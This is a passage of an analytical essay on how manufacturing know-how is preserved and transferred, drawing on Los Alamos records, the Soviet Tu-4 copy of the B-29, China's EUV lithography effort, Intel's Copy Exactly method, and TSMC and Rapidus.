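Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to preserving knowledge. In it, the head of the division that manages weapons data writes that the teams at Rocky Flats documented every process in detail, and that staff now use those records to make better decisions about pits. The laboratory also supports mentoring and the deliberate transfer of tacit knowledge to pass on lessons missing from manuals and databases.

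Its most ambitious tool is Terrier, an AI system for searching classified documents. The developers began by interviewing weapons experts and mapping how the main concepts relate. They estimated that indexing eighty years of documents against this map by hand would have taken one person about 2,000 years. Software now reads the scanned pages, and language models summarize them and pick out keywords, which experts can review. Researchers search the documents by typing a question. More than two million documents were searchable by early 2026.

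Terrier should help with the Rocky Flats problem, where the answer exists but has been boxed up for decades. The magazine gives no figures on how often Terrier finds what people need, and a laboratory's own magazine is unlikely to report its failures. Terrier would have been less help with Fogbank. It might have found the old cleaning procedure, if anyone had recorded it, along with the original scientists' notes on their failed batches. A very good reader might have connected the two and suggested an experiment. But nobody had written down that the impurity mattered, so somebody would still have had to make a batch with more of it to find out.

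Los Alamos also relies on people who have done the work and on places to practise it. The laboratory profiles Frank Gibbs, who stayed at Rocky Flats until it closed in 2005, joined the laboratory's senior leadership in 2018 and called his experience of making pits at Rocky Flats "key". He retired in October 2021, three years before the first production unit. Technicians now rehearse with mock-up equipment in a warehouse before they take it into the plutonium building, so they can make some of their mistakes where they do less harm.

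## Historical records of the Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber

The engineers who restarted Fogbank had records of the process but few people who had run it. In 1945, Soviet engineers had to reverse-engineer the American Boeing B-29 Superfortress, working out how to build a fleet of copies from a finished bomber and some manuals found on board, without help from Boeing. Their copy, the Tupolev Tu-4, left the factory 20 months after Stalin ordered it, a speed that needs explaining if production know-how is so hard to pass on.

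According to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, historians know the project largely through Leonid Kerber, a radio specialist who worked beside the chief designer, Andrei Tupolev. Kerber was well placed to see what happened, but his account first circulated in the early 1970s, 25 years later. Most of the figures below come from popular histories that rely on his account to some degree.

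### Three bombers and an order

In 1944, three B-29s on missions against Japan made emergency landings near Vladivostok. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept the aircraft. It had asked the United States for heavy bombers and been refused, and by one estimate had only 32 serviceable four-engined bombers of its own.

On 22 June 1945, Stalin launched a programme to copy the B-29 exactly within two years and cancelled the bomber Tupolev was already designing. According to *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009), the reasoning was that changing one part would force changes to others, and production would become chaotic.

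Tupolev used each aircraft for a different purpose. His staff dismantled the *General H. H. Arnold Special* in a Moscow hangar. They kept the *Ding Hao!* grounded and intact so they could check how parts had looked before they were taken apart. Test pilots kept flying the *Ramp Tramp* to give the engineers performance data and to train the crews who would fly the copies. A fourth B-29, which had crashed, supplied spare parts.

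Technicians numbered, measured, weighed, photographed and described every component of the dismantled bomber. Analysts worked out what each one was made of, draughtsmen drew it, and Tupolev's bureau assigned it to a design team and a factory. A coordinator named Sklyanskiy filled in four cards for each part on order: one for Tupolev, one for the aviation ministry, one for any other ministry involved and one for the manufacturer.

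Smithsonian magazine reports that the Soviet copy involved about 105,000 parts, 40,000 detailed drawings, a thousand draughtsmen, 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes. These figures are best read as orders of magnitude. Some retellings give 105,000 as the number of drawings, which suggests that someone confused the counts of parts and drawings.

### A sixteenth of an inch

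The standard thickness of the B-29's aluminium skin was 1/16 of an inch, or 1.5875 millimetres. Soviet mills rolled metric sheet and could not produce that thickness, so the engineers had to choose a thicker or thinner sheet for each part.

A flat panel's weight and the pull it can withstand both rise in proportion to its thickness. The load at which it buckles rises with the cube of the thickness, if the alloy, the panel's width and its supports stay the same. A 1.5 mm sheet would therefore be 5.5% lighter than Boeing's but would buckle under a load about 16% smaller. A 1.8 mm sheet would carry about 46% more before buckling but would weigh 13% more. The bomber would have been too heavy if the engineers had used thick sheet everywhere, and too weak if they had used only thin sheet.

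Tupolev's engineers analysed the strength each part needed and used skin between 0.8 and 1.8 mm thick. They could measure the thickness of a Boeing panel, but they could not tell from it what load the panel was designed to carry or how much of the thickness was a safety margin. They therefore had to redo part of the original design work to make a copy. They also reportedly accepted lower official strength margins to avoid more redesign.

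Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the draughtsmen converted every drawing to metric units, but Smithsonian magazine reports that Tupolev decided early against conversion because it would take too long.

According to Smithsonian magazine, the finished Tu-4 was about 1% heavier than the B-29, while according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it came within 1% of its own design weight. This precision is doubtful because 1% of the empty weight is roughly 350 kg, and published empty weights for the Tu-4 differ by more than four times that amount. A Federation of American Scientists data sheet lists 35,270 kg, and another common figure is 36,850 kg. A matching total also doesn't prove that the parts matched, because a heavy part can offset a light one.

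### What the engineers replaced, and what they bought

The Tu-4 was never as exact a copy as Stalin had demanded. It used the Soviet ASh-73TK engine, which produced 2,300 horsepower compared with the American engine's 2,200, and it carried 23 mm cannon instead of half-inch machine guns. Tupolev approved the engine, and Stalin approved the cannon.

New materials caused more trouble. After analysts identified an alloy, Soviet plants had to alter their usual methods to make it. Plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were especially hard to make.

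The most feared item to copy was the fire-control system, which used General Electric analogue computers to let a gunner aim and fire turrets remotely. A team under I. I. Toropov reproduced it, which amazed even Tupolev. Western observers had thought the system was beyond Soviet industry.

Soviet factories could not make the bomber's oversized tyres, so agents looked for them on the war surplus market abroad. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, by a curator at Canada's national science museums, mentions a Soviet attempt in 1946 to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes.

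The Soviet Union could copy the B-29's fire-control computer but not its tyres, probably because engineers can trace a circuit wire by wire and test each piece as they go. The quality of a tyre depends much more on how the factory mixes and cures the rubber, and on having a big enough mould. The fire-control computer was harder to understand, but engineers could learn more about how to make it by examining it.

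Popular accounts include further failures. According to the Cold War Museum, the Soviets couldn't make the wing fuel tanks, and the plexiglass nose distorted the pilots' view. Both claims are plausible, but the museum cites no source for them. The Soviets did copy a repair patch and the exact colour of the interior paint, but the best-known story, that they copied even the flak damage, is an exaggeration. According to Kerber, they copied such details because nobody wanted to give the secret police an excuse to accuse them of disobeying Stalin.

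### Building the process

The Soviets copied the B-29 from a dismantled bomber, but they had to create the production process themselves because they did not get the jigs, presses or trained riveters with the aircraft. Plant No. 22 in Kazan had to install templates, machine tools and jigs, and teach thousands of workers new skills. Suppliers had to do the same for their own parts.

The first Tu-4 rolled out on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May. Three Tu-4s appeared at a Moscow air show that August, and Western observers hoped they were the missing B-29s. A fourth aircraft, a passenger version called the Tu-70, persuaded them otherwise. It was weaker evidence than they thought, because its builders had used the wings and tail of the dismantled B-29.

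Early Tu-4s had overheating engines, runaway propellers and landing gear that wouldn't extend. On one flight, an engine caught fire and nine of the eleven crew parachuted out, but the fire then went out and the pilot landed safely. Some of these problems came from the original design, since the engines of the first B-29s had also overheated. According to Ingenium, the bomber entered service in 1948 but wasn't fully operational until mid-1949.

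Going from rollout to full operation took about 28 months, longer than the 20 months from order to rollout. That period included training aircrews as well as fixing faults and raising output, so it doesn't measure the production ramp alone. But dating the copy's success to the first rollout leaves out more than half of the time between the order and full operation.

It is hard to judge how good the process became, because neither Smithsonian magazine nor Ingenium gives a scrap rate or a cost per aircraft. The total built is also uncertain, since Smithsonian cites archives that put it at 845 and Ingenium reports about a thousand. The Soviet state badly wanted bombers, so it could have tolerated a yield low enough to bankrupt a private firm.

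### Skill and fear

The Soviet aircraft industry already had much relevant experience. During the war it had built 33,000 of one ground-attack aircraft, though that was a much simpler machine. Its engine makers had for years built designs licensed from Wright, which also made the B-29's engines. The cylinders of the copy's ASh-73TK engine resembled those of an American engine that Soviet factories had made since the late 1930s. The engine was the hardest mechanical part of the bomber and the part they had the most relevant experience with, yet they still chose to adapt a design they knew. Tupolev was also partway through designing a comparable bomber, so he knew what questions to ask about the B-29.

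Economists call a firm's ability to understand and use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity, which depends on what the firm already knows. A country without an aircraft industry could have owned the same three B-29s as the Soviet Union and learned very little from them.

The project also relied on fear. Tupolev had spent years as a prisoner. Each ministry had to name an official who would explain late or shoddy parts to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief. Staff at Kazan worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week.

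Fear probably helped the bomber get priority over the factories' other work, but it did not produce the tyres, and it had done little for quality in the past. Soviet designers had produced good prototypes for decades under a regime willing to arrest them, yet the mass-produced versions had regularly fallen short. The 1945 project was the first to combine top priority, a working example to check against and one office that tracked every part. Fear also did harm, for example by leading people to spend hours reproducing a patch.

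### What a finished product reveals

Engineers can learn a lot from a finished product about its shape, its composition, how its parts fit together and what it does. They can learn much less about its tolerances, the limits within which a dimension may vary, because one dismantled aircraft gives only one measurement of each part. If a bracket is 10.02 mm wide, they can't tell whether 10.10 mm would also work.

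Measuring all three aircraft would give only a rough estimate of how much the bracket's width varied. If the widths follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to about six times it. The estimate would also cover only the variation Boeing happened to produce. The aircraft might tolerate far more, or the bracket might matter only in combination with its neighbour.

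Some steps in a manufacturing process leave no trace in the product. In the imaginary insulator plant, the oily rag stops the blanks from sticking in the press, but the kiln then burns the oil off, so even a chemist with a perfect insulator and a perfect laboratory would find no sign of it. Copiers also can't study the parts that failed, because a factory doesn't ship its scrap. Makers of biosimilar medicines face the same problem when they copy a biological drug without access to its maker's process.

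A superhuman modeller would learn more from a B-29 than Tupolev's staff did. It could estimate the load on every panel and might settle the sheet-metal choices in an afternoon. It could often infer how a metal part had been heated and worked from its grain structure. But different processes can produce the same part, and the Soviets needed a process that worked on their own machines. The modeller couldn't learn about the presses in Kazan from the bomber, so it would have to measure or run them.

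### Has copying become harder?

The Tu-4 may have been built when military technology was easier to copy. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, the political scientists Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that military technology has become exponentially more complex, which has changed how firms produce it and made it harder to imitate. They argue that this added difficulty cancels out the help from globalization and better communications, and they reject the common assumption that latecomers can catch up cheaply by borrowing the leader's research. They contrast Imperial Germany, which built a match for the British battleship *Dreadnought*, with China, which has struggled to match American stealth fighters.

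The same authors write in War on the Rocks that extremely minor imperfections can make an entire modern weapon fail, much as a small loss at each step of the 500-step process ruins the total. Robert Farley, summarizing their argument in The Diplomat (2019), emphasizes the growing complexity of the industrial base behind the weapon.

Farley also objected that China is behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. The brothers addressed this in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). The objection doesn't refute their argument, because one country can be second best at a task that is hard for everyone. But two cases a century apart can't isolate the effect of complexity, since Germany before 1914 was Britain's industrial equal and China began much further behind. The leading country also keeps advancing. Jets soon made the bomber the Soviets copied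 obsolete, but nobody counts the copy as a failure to catch up.

A jet engine's turbine blade shows how the argument could apply to a single part. In a modern fighter, the blade sits in gas hotter than its melting point. It survives because its maker casts it as a single crystal with fine cooling passages inside. A rival with a stolen blade can cut it open, map the passages and measure the alloy. The rival can't learn from the blade how fast the foundry drew the mould out of the furnace, what the ceramic core was made of or how many castings were scrapped. A flaw may appear only after hundreds of hours of running, so each correction takes a long time to test. Engines are therefore probably part of China's difficulty, but Gilli and Gilli's case concerns whole fighters and can't show how large a part.

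### The prototype in Shenzhen

The closest modern counterpart to the Tu-4 is a Chinese attempt to copy the machines that print the most advanced chips. The machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells them. Lasers strike droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a plasma that gives off the light. Mirrors made by the German firm Zeiss focus it, because ordinary lenses would absorb it.

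Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. It generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The article relies mainly on two unnamed sources, and the Chinese authorities did not comment.

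The team had no complete machine to dismantle, if ASML is right that it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. The team did have salvaged parts and former ASML engineers, and the sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without those engineers. This is evidence that experienced people are valuable, but it doesn't show whether the engineers contributed tacit knowledge or trade secrets they could have written down.

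About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble lithography components, earning a bonus when they succeed. A camera films each desk, and the footage shows how a beginner learns to assemble a part, though it can't show how Zeiss polished a mirror.

ASML's machine has more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). The count for the B-29 is about the same. The two counts probably use different definitions, but they suggest that the number of parts doesn't explain why the newer machine is harder to copy. The precision of the parts and of the suppliers' processes matters more.

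By autumn 2026, the prototype had still not made a chip, according to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. A separate Chinese start-up claimed an EUV light source of just over 15 watts, about 3% of the roughly 500 watts that commercial machines need. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable machine within ten years.

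China has made more progress with the previous generation of lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. Potkin reported in July 2026, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, that a state-owned firm had begun making immersion machines, the most advanced type, with about five planned for the year. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Even the flagship Chinese machine uses Zeiss lenses, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The Tu-4 similarly relied on foreign tyres, but unlike the lenses, those were available as war surplus.

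The same report describes Huawei as the project's coordinator, funding suppliers and persuading chipmakers to try their machines. Tupolev's office and the ministries played roughly the same role in 1945. Coordination is necessary, but it can't replace production experience. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, and chipmakers didn't use EUV for commercial production until 2019. Low and colleagues use this history to set the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of commercial Chinese EUV machines. One company's experience is weak evidence, and a follower could be quicker because ASML had to find out whether the technology would work at all. However, ASML had Zeiss to supply its optics, and a Chinese follower would not.

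## Company records of Intel's Copy Exactly method

The chipmaker Intel had a much easier task in moving a process between two of its own plants than Tupolev's engineers, who had a finished bomber to copy but couldn't visit the factory that made it. Intel owned the recipes and the machines, and its engineers could travel freely between the plants. Even so, its copies came out worse than the originals for years. In the early 1990s, Intel responded with a rule called Copy Exactly, under which the receiving plant reproduces the original plant's process down to the bends in the pipes.

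Most of the evidence comes from Intel's own staff. *Intel Technology Journal Q4, 1998* (Chao and Splinter, 1998) introduces an issue of the company's journal that describes the method in detail. Splinter, who ran Intel's manufacturing, recalled a predictable drop in factory performance whenever the company moved a new technology or product into production. On a graph of yield against time, the drop and recovery formed a U, so staff called it the "Intel U". According to TechInsights' *Craig Barrett*, a summary of an interview with Intel's then chairman, staff also used the word "refsnart", which is "transfer" spelled backwards.

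### The same lesson at every factory

In Stanford eCorner's recorded talk *Copy Exactly* (2009), Barrett said that Intel's half-dozen big plants had nominally run the same technology, but each plant manager had absolute control, and the plants used different equipment and recipes. He said that moving a product from one plant to another was nearly impossible.

Chipmakers at the time named each process generation after the size of its smallest features in microns, or thousandths of a millimetre. In the 1.0-micron generation, Intel's first production factory was new and roughly matched the development line. The two diverged late in the second year because the development engineers were working on yield while the factory concentrated on volume. The second and third factories already made other chips, so their engineers altered the new process to suit their existing equipment and methods. Catching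 up took several months of task forces, and by then the first factory had moved further ahead. Intel had to repeat the same learning at every site. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, blamed "uncontrolled engineering innovation" for limiting output in this generation.

On Intel's 0.8-micron process, a reliability fault in the chips delayed a new factory and a new product by three months. The factories' yields took about a year to match.

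The engineers had reasonable grounds for changing a process when they transferred it. Intel had to prove the quality and reliability of its chips again at each new site anyway, so a transfer was a convenient time to bring in a newer machine or a better recipe. In earlier years, when processes were simpler, a few experts could trace whatever went wrong. Intel's problem was therefore mostly deliberate change, but as with Fogbank, the changes did harm because nobody knew which details the process depended on.

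### The rule

Copy Exactly required engineers to copy everything that might affect the process, or how people ran it, down to the finest detail. They could deviate only if an exact copy was physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming competitive benefit. For example, Intel had to allow for the different mains voltage and frequency in Europe.

Intel gave its engineers written answers to the objections they were likely to raise. One objection was that a different pump, with fewer bends in its vacuum line, must be acceptable if the pressure was the same. Intel rejected this because two pumping systems can hold the same steady pressure under good conditions but behave differently while a valve is opening or once the pump has aged. Testing every such condition would take a very long time, and copying the vacuum line makes the tests unnecessary.

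Intel had learned this from experience. The length of a hose that cooled an electrode had once had a "catastrophic" effect, and the cause was very hard to find. As with the length of the lead in the TEA laser, anyone could have measured it, but nobody had a reason to. Barometric pressure and the temperature of the rinse water had also begun to matter as chip features shrank. Some of these conditions can't be copied. Air pressure 1,500 metres above sea level is about a sixth lower than on the coast, so a factory at that altitude has to control the pressure or show that it makes no difference.

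Copying the hardware protects against differences that nobody has thought of. For variables that engineers could measure, Intel required a match at four levels, with a formal statistical test at each. Earlier transfers had usually focused on the last level. The right-hand column gives the equivalent of each level for the imaginary insulator plant.

| Level | What Intel's engineers compared | Insulator plant |
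|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Gas flows, temperatures, pressures and electrical power supplied to each machine | Powder moisture, pressing force, kiln temperature |
| Step outputs | Thickness, resistance and composition of each layer | Size and density of the pressed blanks |
| Modules | Simple test structures, such as capacitors and winding metal lines | Test bars after pressing, firing and glazing |
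| Product | Characteristics of the finished chip | Results of the final test |

If a test failed, the engineers had to find the root cause, going back to the previous level if necessary. They were forbidden to make a compensating adjustment. For example, if a furnace ran slightly cool and deposited a film that was 2% too thin, an engineer could leave the wafer in about 2% longer so that the film passed the thickness check. But the film would still have formed at the wrong temperature, which might change its internal stress and make it peel many steps later. The receiving site would then differ from the donor in both temperature and deposition time, and the thickness check would no longer reveal the problem.

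The donor site's process kept changing during a transfer because its developers were still finishing it, so Intel began joint change control before the transfer started. Both lines adopted each approved change within a week or on an agreed schedule. Engineers at the receiving site could propose improvements, but every site had to adopt them at the same time.

Intel treated the first machine of each type at a receiving site as a change in itself. Engineers audited it and recorded any differences from the donor site's machine on an Equipment Difference Form, along with the risks and a plan for dealing with them, and managers reviewed the form. Teams from both sites continued to audit the two lines for a while after the transfer, and everyone worked from the same documents.

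Plant managers lost a lot of authority under Copy Exactly. According to Barrett, when he announced it to 21 senior manufacturing executives, one asked whether they would vote on it, and he replied that they would but that he had 22 votes.

### Ten differences or two

The method also made faults easier to trace. During the 0.5-micron transfer, engineers found a subtle problem in the chips' fine metal lines. They reviewed the exceptions they had allowed, looked for copying errors, and narrowed the problem to two possible causes. Within a week, a simple experiment on test wafers showed that somebody had mistyped a recipe. Intel's engineers thought finding the error would have taken many weeks under the old approach.

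Suppose a receiving site differs from its donor in ten ways, and each difference has two possible values, the donor's and the new one. The number of combinations is

2¹⁰ = 1,024

With two suspects, there are only

2² = 4

In practice, engineers rarely need to try all 1,024. If a single difference causes the fault, they can restore the donor's values one at a time and find it in at most ten trials, or keep halving the list and find it in at most four. The search is harder if either of two differences is enough to spoil the chip, because restoring any one value won't fix it and the engineers may have to try as many as 45 pairs. A wafer can spend weeks in the line, so even a few dozen trials take a long time unless they can run at the same time.

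A short list of differences helps only if it includes the cause. The typing error was not on the list because nobody had approved it as an exception, so finding it depended on the audits.

### What the results are worth

At 0.5 micron, two new factories started with the same yields as the development line, and yields at all three then improved together. By 0.25 micron, Intel said new factories routinely matched their donor factories from the first trial wafer. Splinter called the Intel U "non-existent". Intel could also move products to whichever plant had free capacity, and many customers stopped requiring chips to be requalified when production moved.

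These results are Intel's own, and they come from comparing newer process generations with older ones, without a control group, when other things had also changed. Barrett recalled that Intel's executives toured Japanese factories for about two years in the mid-1980s. The company then trained its whole staff in statistical process control and experimental design, and its manufacturing had improved dramatically by about 1990. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) dates the new method to around 1991, so some of the later gains probably came from the training. However, Intel's post-mortem on the 0.8-micron trouble dates from December 1991, so the training evidently hadn't solved the transfer problem. It is also hard to explain why the period of unequal yields fell from about a year to almost nothing without Copy Exactly, the one change aimed directly at that problem.

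Copy Exactly didn't guarantee an easy ramp, because copying a process precisely doesn't fix faults in the donor's process. Terwiesch and Xu mention that Intel later struggled to raise the yield of its 0.18-micron Pentium, while AMD ramped a competing chip effectively and gained market share.

### Copying without understanding

An exact copy of the insulator plant would include the oily rag and the dry press room, although nobody there knows that either matters. The method can therefore transfer know-how that nobody has identified. Because it doesn't require anyone to understand the process, the receiving site's engineers end up understanding it no better than the donor's. If the maker of a pump goes out of business, none of them will know whether the bends in its vacuum line matter, and every factory will have the problem at once. The method also requires a donor site that is still running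 and open to inspection, which neither the Fogbank team nor Tupolev had.

Exact copying removes some of the evidence people could learn from. If every factory has the same hose, production data cannot show what a longer one does. Even a superhuman modeller with the logs of six identical plants would have to work out the effect from physics or ask someone to fit a different hose. Intel's mismatched plants of the 1980s varied much more, but so many things differed at once that their records would have been hard to interpret.

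Intel's engineers warned against spending time and money matching things that had no effect on the process. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, since Copy Exactly exists because nobody knows which things those are. In 2009, Barrett told a Stanford audience that Intel's factories had the same paint and tiles.

### When freezing a process pays

Terwiesch and Xu asked when a firm should stop improving its process during a ramp. In their mathematical model, managers can spend money on two activities. *Learning* means getting better at running the current recipe, which raises yield. *Process change* means altering the recipe or the equipment, which lowers the cost of each unit started but makes some of what staff have learned irrelevant. They compare this to a pianist who has mastered an easy piece and sounds worse for a while after moving to a harder one.

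At any moment, the plant's knowledge of its current process is

K = K₀ + a × L − b × C

where K₀ is its knowledge at the start, L is the total learning effort so far and C is the total process change so far. The constant *a* measures how quickly effort becomes knowledge, and *b* measures how much knowledge each unit of change destroys. Yield rises with K, but by less and less as it approaches 100%. The cost of a good unit is the cost of a unit started divided by the yield.

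A made-up example shows why timing matters. A change cuts the cost of each unit started from $100 to $90, but the disruption increases the share of units scrapped by a fifth. Early in the ramp, when half the units fail, the yield drops from 50% to 40%:

$100 / 0.50 = $200, but $90 / 0.40 = $225

Later, when only a tenth of the units fail, the yield drops from 90% to 88%:

$100 / 0.90 ≈ $111, but $90 / 0.88 ≈ $102

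The same change loses money early in the ramp but saves money later. In the model, delaying a change can be profitable even when making it costs nothing.

Under the best policy, managers leave the process alone and put their effort into learning until knowledge reaches a threshold. When Terwiesch and Xu simulated a plant that started with little knowledge, the best policy allowed no process change for the first two units of time. Freezing the process was more attractive when the plant understood it poorly at the start, when it was hard to improve, or when small changes did a lot of damage. A freeze also suited products with short lives or steeply growing demand, because a period of low yield then lost more sales.

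Terwiesch and Xu's theory fits chipmaking well, but it doesn't prove that Intel was right. They chose the numbers in their examples to illustrate the theory, and the Intel Foundation partly funded their work. Their model also covers only one plant, so it explains freezing a process over time rather than copying it from one site to another. They note that a firm with several plants has more reasons to copy exactly, but leave that case to future research.

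According to Terwiesch and Xu, most other chipmakers knew about Copy Exactly but didn't adopt it, preferring to change their processes much more aggressively during production ramp-up. This is mild evidence against the method, although a firm with one big factory has less to gain from it.

An earlier paper, *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (Terwiesch and Bohn, 2001), models learning as a series of deliberate experiments that take up machine time. A plant that runs more experiments this month has fewer chips to sell.

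### What copying costs

The most obvious drawback of Copy Exactly is old equipment. If a new factory must use the same machines as the development line, it can't buy better models released since. Terwiesch and Xu quote a marketing director at an equipment maker who complained that Intel used "some of the oldest equipment in the business". He had an interest in selling newer machines, but the rule would lead to the situation he described.

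Good ideas also take longer to reach the factory floor. Barrett admitted that the system drove many of his staff "nuts" because they wanted to "twist knobs" and tune their own plants. He answered that French fries taste the same at every McDonald's. A common recipe may well be slightly wrong for every factory, but Intel accepted this so that it could predict how each one would behave.

The method also ties a firm to its suppliers. A supplier that improves a chemical or a valve must introduce the change on Intel's development line before it reaches the factories. Intel's *Information for Potential Suppliers* lists standardized equipment and a smaller supplier base among the aims of central purchasing. The drawback is that a bad batch or a fire at one supplier can affect every plant at once.

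Intel's engineers warned against using Copy Exactly to develop a new process, because the discipline would stifle the creativity that development needs. They also thought that established factories should stay matched but need not always be identical, so that one site could test a new approach before the others adopted it. Copy Exactly is therefore a temporary method for transferring a process, and a firm that applied it permanently would stop improving.

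### Intel in 2025 and 2026

Intel still follows the sequence that Copy Exactly was built for. Its *Annual Report* for 2024 describes the Oregon campus as the place where engineers design and validate new processes before other plants scale them up. Some transfers have also included equipment from the originating plant. The first big tool for Fab 34 in Ireland arrived by air from an Intel plant in Oregon.

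Intel still needs its suppliers to cooperate, and it gives them an online tool to forecast changes to their materials, equipment and services and to track Intel's response. Intel also transfers know-how between its sites in more than one direction. DigiTimes reported in April 2025 that Intel was passing expertise from Ireland to Arizona and Oregon to keep its sites consistent.

The newest example is 18A, Intel's most advanced process in volume production. Intel (2025) planned to start production in Oregon and then ramp up in Arizona. Tom's Hardware inferred that Intel wanted to raise the yield on its development line before sending the recipe to Arizona, which is how Copy Exactly is supposed to work. According to TechSpot, both sites were running 18A by July 2026 and together producing about 30,000 wafers a month. These reports are consistent with Copy Exactly, but they don't establish whether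 the two sites match in details such as pipe bends.

The yield of 18A has been a separate problem. Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, said in February 2026 that it was weak when he took over and that he had brought in outside help, as Converge Digest reported. In May he said yields were improving by 7% to 8% a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's fab roadmap examined*. Joint change control can spread such gains to both sites quickly once engineers have found them, but until then the Arizona factory could match Oregon perfectly and still scrap many chips.

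## Case reports of chip and battery processes moved abroad

Intel moved its processes between its own plants, and most of the staff already knew how to make chips. Several recent attempts to start chip or battery production in a new country have lacked one or both of these advantages. They also differ in what the new site had to copy. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC took a mature process to its own new plant in Arizona. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, began with prototypes from an IBM research laboratory. Northvolt, in Sweden, had no site to copy from, so it bought machines and hired people who knew how to run them.

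### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC, which makes chips to other firms' designs, announced a plant in Arizona in 2020 and planned to start production there in 2024. In July 2023, its chairman moved the date to 2025, saying that too few local workers had the skills to install the equipment. TSMC brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. Arizona's building unions objected that their members could do the work, so the delay may reflect a labour dispute as well as a shortage of know-how. TSMC also sent several hundred newly hired American engineers to Taiwan, often for a year or more, to learn in a working plant.

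Mass production began in the last quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026), so the plant met its original target year after all. Its yields were apparently good from the start. According to someone who listened to an October 2024 webinar, the head of TSMC's American business said the plant's yield was about four percentage points higher than at similar plants in Taiwan. Three months later, the chief executive told investors that the yields were comparable to those in Taiwan.

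Neither man gave the actual yields, so the four-point lead is hard to interpret. An improvement from 92% to 96% would halve the scrap, but one from 60% to 64% would cut it by only a tenth. Newer machines or easier chips might also explain the lead. But even equal yields would be impressive, since Intel's plants had once taken about a year to reach matching yields.

TSMC had several advantages in Arizona. The plant makes chips on N4, a refinement of a process that TSMC had run in volume in Taiwan since 2020, so its engineers had already found most of the faults. The donor site was still running, and staff travelled in both directions. Before the plant opened, the American trainees had also done much of their learning in Taiwan, where a trainee's mistake was easier to catch. If several hundred people trained for about a year each, that comes to several hundred person-years, so the transfer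 still required a lot of relearning.

The second Arizona plant will also receive a mature process. Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* reports that TSMC is installing machinery there and aims to make 3-nanometre chips in volume from the third quarter of 2027. By then, TSMC's plants in Taiwan will have been making such chips for nearly five years. According to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, installation at the third plant should begin in September 2027. TSMC started building a fifth plant in December 2026. It would probably not keep expanding if the first plant made bad chips, although political pressure to manufacture in America is another reason to build.

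TSMC's complaints about Arizona are mostly about problems other than yield. A senior Taiwanese official who visited in May 2026 told reporters that the company was worried about water, electricity, state regulations, labour and visas for foreign staff. It also hoped that its Taiwanese suppliers of chemicals and equipment would follow it to the United States. The official didn't list yield, but a company talking to a government official will naturally raise problems that governments can help with.

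A supplier probably caused the plant's worst reported setback. The Russian trade site MForum.ru, relying on unnamed insiders, reports in *TSMC планирует построить 12 фабов в Аризоне* (2026) that a power cut at a gas supplier stopped production for several hours in the third quarter of 2025. TSMC scrapped thousands of wafers, and the plant's quarterly profit fell by 99%. The site treats this as a sign that operations were run less well than in Taiwan. That may be partly right, since a more experienced plant might have had better backup arrangements, but more skill on the production line would not have kept the gas flowing. Focus Taiwan reported that the plant still made a profit of about $514 million for the year.

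### Rapidus and IBM

Rapidus attempted something much harder. In 2024, a web page from the Government of Japan (2024) described 40-nanometre chips as the most advanced that Japan produced, while plants elsewhere were mass-producing 3-nanometre ones. Rapidus, which several large Japanese companies had founded in 2022, proposed to go straight to 2 nanometres by 2027. (Unlike the micron figures of Intel's older processes, these no longer measure anything on the chip.)

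The process came from IBM's laboratory in Albany, New York, which had produced a 2-nanometre chip in 2021. It uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel the current flows through. IBM Research's *Leading the future of semiconductors in Japan* described the devices as still at an early stage and said IBM and Rapidus would turn the design into chips ready for production. IBM no longer runs any chip plants, according to heise online's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer*. It could therefore show Rapidus how to make a good transistor, but it had no production line whose yield Rapidus could try to match.

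Most of the engineers who travelled went from Japan to Albany. The first group went in April 2023, according to DigiTimes, which also reported that Rapidus was recruiting people who had developed chips at big Japanese firms between the 1990s and the early 2000s. These recruits knew how a chip plant worked, but their experience predated EUV production by more than a decade. Rapidus sent about 150 engineers in all. By June 2025, about half had returned and were leading the work at the new plant in Hokkaido, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Rapidus’ 2nm Chip Mass Production ‘Progressing as Expected’* (2025). IBM sent only about ten engineers to Japan, according to Hsiao's *IBM eyes deeper partnership with Rapidus for sub-1nm chip development*.

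The project went quickly at first. According to *Up and Running with Rapidus* (Koike, 2025), a slide presentation by the company's chief executive, construction began in September 2023, the EUV machine arrived in December 2024, and the first batch of wafers entered the line on 16 June 2025. Rapidus measured working transistors on 10 July, 31 months after it signed the agreement with IBM. The transistors were the same type IBM had prototyped, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Flags U.S. Firms as Potential Customers* (2025).

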